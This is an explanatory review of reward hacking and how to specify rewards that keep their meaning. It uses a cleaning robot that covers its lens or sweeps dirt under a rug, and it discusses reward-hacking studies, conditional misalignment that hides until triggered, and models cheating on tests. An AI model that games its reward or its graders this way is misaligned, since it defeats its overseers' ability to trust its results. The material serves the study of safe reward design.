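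These experiments don't show that models respond to hyperintensional differences. Different programs satisfy "solve the problem" and "pass only this test", so the two instructions already differ in intension. The closest thing to a test of synonyms was an unplanned comparison in an experiment on flattery. Wichers and colleagues trained a model on conversations in which it praised users for correct answers to arithmetic problems, which also taught it to agree with wrong ones. The instruction "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced this effect, but "Respond as if the above solution is correct" worked much less well. Few people would see an important difference between the two instructions, so the model may have been reacting to something other than their meaning.

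Inoculated models can also retain what they learned without showing it in response to ordinary requests. In two of the six models that Wichers and colleagues examined, inoculation made the model more likely to misbehave when asked. Tan and colleagues found that the instruction "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misbehavior in a model inoculated against it, although the instruction had not appeared in training and doesn't ask for broad misbehavior. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns more generally that common remedies for emergent misalignment can hide it until something in the context triggers it.

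## How can a reward or an evaluation be specified so that it keeps its meaning?

A designer who can't write a perfect proxy can still try to make an imperfect one safer. Researchers have proposed treating the written reward as a clue to what the designer wants, limiting how far a system pursues it, asking people about unclear cases, stating the objective in words, and searching for failures before use. These proposals are easier to compare when applied to the cleaning robot, whose reward function gives 10 when its camera detects no dirt, even if a cloth covers the lens.

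### Treating the written reward as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gave an early mathematical version of the idea that a machine should treat its written goal as a guess. A designer chooses a reward function with certain environments in mind, so the function is good evidence of how she wants the machine to behave in those environments, but weak evidence about anything they didn't contain.

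Suppose a reward function consists of weights *w* on a list of features. After seeing the written weights *w̃* and the training environment *M̃*, the robot gives each candidate *w* for the intended weights the probability

P(*w* | *w̃*, *M̃*) ∝ P(*w*) × exp(β *w*·φ̃) / Z(*w*)

Here φ̃ lists the features the robot would produce on average in training if it followed the written reward, so *w*·φ̃ is the value of that behavior under candidate *w*. P(*w*) is that candidate's prior probability, and β is higher for a designer who is better at choosing rewards. Z(*w*) sums the exponential term over every reward function the designer could have written, so a candidate doesn't become more probable just by assigning high value to all behavior.

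Suppose the cleaning robot's two features are a no-dirt reading and a covered lens. It is already given that cleaning subtracts 5 from the reward and covering the lens subtracts 1. Suppose also that there are three equally likely candidate rewards, that the designer could have written any of them, and that β is 1. The training rooms contained no cloths, so the first two candidates would both make the robot clean, and cleaning scores 5 under each. Cleaning scores −5 under the third, which would make the robot do nothing. Before rescaling, the first two each get a weight of e<sup>5</sup> / (2e<sup>5</sup> + 1) ≈ 0.498, and the third gets e<sup>−5</sup> / (2e<sup>−5</sup> + 1) ≈ 0.007.

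| Weight on no-dirt reading | Weight on covered lens | Probability | Value of cleaning | Value of covering the lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 49.7% | 5 | 9 |
| 10 | −10 | 49.7% | 5 | −1 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.7% | −5 | −1 |

The designer wrote the first row, but the robot treats the second as equally likely to be what the designer meant, because the two never differed in training. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had their robot sample candidate rewards and choose the plan with the best worst-case score. In this example, a small sample would probably contain only the first two rows. Cleaning would then score at least 5 and covering the lens could score −1, so the robot would clean.

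If the sample included the third row, doing nothing would look safest, because it scores 0 under every candidate. Comparing each plan with the robot's behavior in training gave better results. Relative to cleaning, the worst-case scores are 0 for cleaning, −5 for doing nothing and −6 for covering the lens, so the robot cleans even when the sample includes all three candidates.

"Inverse Reward Design" tested its method in Lavaland, a grid where a simulated robot crosses dirt and grass to reach a target. The training maps had no lava, and the test maps were 5% lava. The robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. In another version, two sensors agreed about every square in training, but in testing, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other. The robot usually preferred targets on which both sensors agreed. A cleaning robot with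 a camera and a dust sensor could apply the same caution.

The method worked less well when the written reward relied on a classifier that sorted every square into a familiar terrain. The robot had to explain behavior based on the classifier's labels by using a weighted sum of its raw observations, but the labels aren't such a sum. The researchers also chose the written rewards themselves instead of asking people to design them. They pointed out that a cautious robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, and that the method can't work if no candidate comes close to the intended reward.

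Later work relaxed some of these conditions. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets the designer write a separate reward for each environment and combines them as independent evidence of the intended reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps the written reward simple but allows more complicated intended rewards, as long as the system can estimate their probabilities. According to *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021), such systems can also ask the user about situations where they are very uncertain, so the robot could ask about the cloth instead of guessing.

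### Staying where the proxy was accurate

Another approach keeps the system close to behavior for which the proxy was informative. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start with a *base policy*, such as ordinary human driving. They call a proxy *r-correlated* if its correlation with the true reward is some *r* above 0 over the states and actions that the base policy visits. They say reward hacking occurs if a policy trained on this proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This definition excludes harmless disagreements between the proxy and the true reward, unlike the stricter notion of hackability that Skalse and colleagues studied.

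To avoid such losses, they subtract a penalty from the proxy score *J* of a policy π:

*J*(π) − λ√χ², where λ = σ√(1 − *r*²)

σ is the standard deviation of the proxy under the base policy. χ² measures how far the new policy's *occupancy*, the share of time it spends in each state taking each action, departs from the base policy's. To calculate it, we square each of the new policy's shares, divide by the base policy's share, add the results and subtract 1. A policy that spends much of its time in a rare situation therefore pays heavily.

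Suppose the robot's base policy spends 50% of its time with a clean floor and an open lens, 49% with a dirty floor and an open lens, and 1% with a dirty floor and a cloth that fell over the lens. The proxy is 1 when the reading shows no dirt, and the true reward is 1 when the floor is clean. Their correlation is about 0.98, σ is about 0.5, and λ is about 0.099.

| Policy | Proxy | χ² | Penalty | Proxy minus penalty |
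|---|---|---|---|---|
| Floor always clean, lens open | 1 | 1 | 0.099 | 0.901 |
| Base policy | 0.51 | 0 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Floor always dirty, lens covered | 1 | 99 | 0.985 | 0.015 |

The proxy alone can't distinguish the first policy from the last, but the penalty makes the last one the worst of the three. This calculation depends on the 1% of accidents. If no cloth had ever fallen, the correlation would be 1 and λ would be 0. The guarantee covers only policies that stay within situations the base policy visits, so the designer would have to rule out the covered lens in some other way.

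Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in five settings, including three simulators that Pan and colleagues had used. In the glucose simulator, they reversed Pan and colleagues' choice by making health the objective and basing the proxy mainly on cost. The table gives the median true reward for the best penalty weight they tried. The usual penalty for chatbots limits changes in the *actions* a policy chooses in each state.

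| Setting | Base policy | Proxy without penalty | Usual penalty on actions | χ² penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
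| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

In the chatbot setting, where each response counts as a single action, penalizing occupancy is equivalent to penalizing actions. In the glucose setting, giving slightly less insulin each time barely changes the actions but eventually leaves the patient with dangerous glucose levels. The occupancy penalty responds to those levels, and it closed about 86% of the gap between the base policy and training on the true reward there, but only about 11% in the pandemic setting.

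These gains are somewhat optimistic, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best weight using the true reward, which designers normally don't have. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) makes this criticism and proposes training against the worst reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. The resulting policies did better in the worst case than Laidlaw and colleagues'. Liu, Sun and Zheng also found that policies trained with the earlier method sometimes entered situations the base policy never visited, because the network that estimates occupancy had too little training. Training that network more reduced the problem considerably.

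A penalty can also block the improvements a designer wants. In *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) tested whether any penalty weight would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both a safe starting policy and a hacking one. In a diamond-collecting game, no weight did so in any of ten runs. In their version of the tomato task, a suitable weight existed in at most 30% of runs. They compared only these three policies and didn't train new ones with the penalty, so an intermediate policy might have done better.

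One alternative is to check each surprising experience before the system learns from it. The system forecasts how it would behave after training with the experience and without it, then scores both forecasts by its current estimate of future reward. It discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. In seven simulated tasks, this did about as well as training on the true reward, though freezing the initial reward model was enough in five of them.

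This check would help the cleaning robot only if it could already tell a clean floor from a reading of no dirt. The tomato task has the same difficulty, because a bucket makes all the tomatoes look watered to the agent. The method worked there only after the researchers supplied a model of which tomatoes were really watered.

### Asking where the examples run out

The forum post *Reward Function Design* suggests that limiting how closely training fits a system's desires to its reward could help prevent the system from exploiting errors in that reward. It argues that stopping this process after a set time is too crude and that more selective limits are preferable, but that such limits raise the problem of how the system should extend its goals to new situations. Concept extrapolation is an attempt to solve that problem. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) defines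 it as extending a concept to a new context while preserving as much of its meaning as possible.

People once defined death, for example, by a stopped heart. That worked because a stopped heart, permanent unresponsiveness and a decaying brain occurred together. Once surgeons could stop a heart and restart it, a police robot using the old definition would arrest them for killing their patients. The robot needs to detect that these features no longer always occur together, then work out which of them mattered.

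Stuart Armstrong describes one way to preserve the intended meaning in *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, an interview on the AXRP podcast: the system produces several generalizations that fit its labeled examples, and people choose between them. His group's benchmark has pictures of smiling faces with the word "happy" on them and unsmiling faces with the word "sad". Later pictures mix the faces and words. The system should produce one classifier for expressions and another for text, because the original labels fit both.

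The hard part is deciding which generalizations to consider. In a simpler test, each image shows two zeros or two ones, stacked vertically. People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but any curve in either digit could also be used to sort the images correctly. Armstrong says that unlabeled images can narrow the choice. If many of them show a zero above a one, the system learns that the top and bottom digits can vary separately, while the parts of a single digit still occur together.

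The cleaning robot could use its own recordings in the same way. If its camera detects no dirt under a cloth while its wheels are still picking up grit, then a no-dirt reading no longer means the floor is free of grit. The robot can show its owner this case and ask whether she wants a no-dirt reading or a grit-free floor.

Asking can be efficient. If twenty situations are unobserved and each has a yes-or-no answer, over a million rules are possible, but twenty answers determine which one is right. However, twenty yes-or-no facts about a room, such as whether a cloth is on the lens, combine into over a million situations. That is too many to ask about individually, so the method relies on finding the few distinctions that matter.

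Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues also tested a proprietary version on CoinRun, the game in which trained agents ran past the coin, and reported that it solved the problem without new information about rewards. These are small tests in which people can easily recognize the right answer. Armstrong says it is easy to construct toy cases where extrapolation succeeds and others where it fails, and that no theory shows whether it will work for human values. The method also doesn't help if every candidate shares the same mistake, or if the owner can't tell which candidate is right.

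### Putting the objective into words

Designers can state an objective in ordinary words and have a language model apply it. OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models describe at length how the companies want their models to behave. A *rubric grader* is a language model that scores work against a written list of criteria, and developers can use the score as a reward.

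A rubric for the cleaning robot might give 6 points for a clean floor, 2 for leaving every sensor uncovered and 2 for putting the furniture back. This rubric captures what the owner means much better than a camera reading does. A capable grader can also account for things the owner didn't write down, such as that a puddle of oil isn't clean.

But the robot's reward still depends on the grader's verdicts. If *a<sub>i</sub>* is the number of points for criterion *i*, the objective and the reward are

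objective = Σ *a<sub>i</sub>c<sub>i</sub>*(room)  and  reward = Σ *a<sub>i</sub>g<sub>i</sub>*(evidence)

where *c<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the room meets the criterion, and *g<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if the grader judges from the evidence that it does. The words of the rubric describe *c<sub>i</sub>*, but training maximizes *g<sub>i</sub>*. If the evidence is a set of photographs that the robot takes, it can sweep the dirt under a rug and still get all 10 points. Adding "including under the rug" fixes that case, but the robot may find another place that the photographs don't show.

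Written instructions can make a large difference to how much a model cheats, as they did for GPT-5 on short programming problems with impossible tests. But that experiment changed the model's instructions, not how it was graded in training.

The best evidence about the grader comes from an experiment in which Laidlaw and colleagues trained a chatbot to score well on a small reward model, itself trained on people's preferences. They used a larger reward model to represent the true reward. Without a penalty, training lowered the chatbot's score on the larger model from 16.37 to 9.16, while training with the χ² penalty raised it slightly to 16.94. They didn't train a chatbot directly on the larger model because they found that a chatbot could exploit it too, given enough optimization.

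More graders may not solve the problem. Liu and colleagues tried a group of reward models in a similar chatbot setting and found only limited improvement over the base policy. These models had learned their standards from examples, whereas people can read and correct a rubric's criteria. That makes a rubric's mistakes easier to find, but the grader still has to interpret the criteria. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) similarly argues that a learned reward model remains a proxy because its training is imperfect.

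*Reward Function Design* argues that if a grader judges only outward behavior, a penalty for lying looks the same, from the system's side, as a penalty for getting caught lying. The post suggests that a reward function could also use the system's internal activity. For the robot, that might mean checking whether its plan involves the rug. But that check would be another measurement that the robot could learn to satisfy during training.

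### Looking for failures before use

Before relying on a proxy, designers can also look for cases where it disagrees with the objective. Mathematicians do this when they add test lemmas to a formal definition or try to disprove a statement. For the cleaning robot, an engineer could set up rooms with cloths, rugs and smeared lenses, then have someone wipe the floor with a white glove to check for dirt. The glove test must not be part of the reward, or the robot may learn to clean only where the glove usually goes.

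Franklin and colleagues mention an image classifier that seemed good at detecting collapsed lungs but was detecting chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat the condition. Images of treated patients couldn't reveal the mistake because they showed both a collapsed lung and a drain. Revealing it required images of patients who hadn't yet received a drain, the patients who most needed a diagnosis. Franklin and colleagues recommend testing on data that differs noticeably from the training data, and repeating the tests as conditions change.

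A computer can do part of the search. Liu and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and their method finds the weights under which a policy does worst while the proxy keeps its assumed correlation with the true reward. A designer can read these weights to see which features the policy neglects. If the robot did worst when the weight on dirt under furniture was high, she would know to check how well it cleans there.

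They also scored policies on features that were missing from training. The version of their method that relied on known features had performed best when tested on those features, but its performance fell when the test included new ones. The more general version's performance barely changed. If the researchers had tested only on the training features, they would have favored the version whose advantage depended on those features.

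Finding no failures provides only limited assurance. If the robot would fail in 1% of ordinary rooms, the chance of seeing no failure in 300 randomly chosen rooms is 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 5%. An engineer who sees none can therefore be fairly confident that the failure rate in such rooms is below 1%. The calculation doesn't apply if the robot later learns to create the unusual conditions itself, because the rooms it works in are then no longer a random sample.

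The second measure also has to be independent of the first, because another camera of the same kind would miss the same dirt. And if a company trains twenty robots and sells the one with the best glove score, it has started to optimize the glove test, even though no robot received the score as a reward. Laidlaw and colleagues did something similar when they picked penalty weights by true reward. A company can reduce this problem by holding back one more test for the robot it finally chooses.

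### What training can't guarantee

Even a perfect reward function leaves the question of whether training will produce a system that maximizes it. Maier and colleagues call the belief that it will the *Objective Satisfaction Assumption* and argue that it fails in all realistic conditions. They divide the difference between a trained model and the best possible one into three parts:

- *Approximation error* arises because a model of limited size can't represent every possible rule.
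- *Estimation error* arises because the training data are only a sample of the situations the model will face.
- *Optimization error* arises because training stops before it finds the model that fits those data best.

The optimization error can be negative, so it isn't quite right to say, as they do, that all three errors are at least 0 and that any one above 0 is enough to refute the assumption. Suppose the lowest possible average loss in real use is 0.10, and the best model of the chosen size has a loss of 0.11. The model that fits the training data best has a loss of 0.15 in real use, because it has also fitted accidents of the sample. Stopping training early might produce a model with a loss of 0.13. The approximation error is then 0.01, the estimation error 0.04, and the optimization error −0.02. The errors can partly cancel, and developers often stop early for this reason. The total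 still can't be negative, and for a complicated task it will almost certainly be above 0.

A small total error may also have no effect on what a system does. If cleaning is worth 5, doing nothing 0 and covering the lens −1, a robot that misjudges each value by less than 2.5 will still clean. In a world with only a few situations, an engineer can check the trained robot's choice in every one. Maier and colleagues accept that the assumption would hold with unlimited model size, data and computing power.

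Maier and colleagues go on to argue that strong optimization can turn small errors into large failures. They rely on mathematical results, proved for particular families of probability distributions, about the gap between a proxy and the true goal. Optimizing the proxy stays useful if extreme values of the gap are rarer than extreme values of the goal, but can eventually lower the goal if they are more common. They consider the harmful case a plausible default for general-purpose AI, because the gap can grow in so many ways, and conclude that developers need to limit optimization. Their concern is reasonable, but they don't measure the gap for any real system.

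The danger is smaller if the gap between the proxy and the objective can be limited. If the proxy is never wrong by more than *d* for any outcome the system can bring about, then the outcome with the highest proxy score is at most 2*d* worse than the best one. For the cleaning robot, *d* is 10, because covering the lens scores 9 on the proxy and −1 on the objective. The guarantee therefore allows a loss of up to 20, which is too large to be useful. But if the engineer fits a guard that keeps cloths off the lens, and nothing else can fool the camera, *d* falls to 0 without any change to the reward function. She can do this because she knows which outcomes the robot can bring about, which is much harder to establish for a system that writes software or runs a company.
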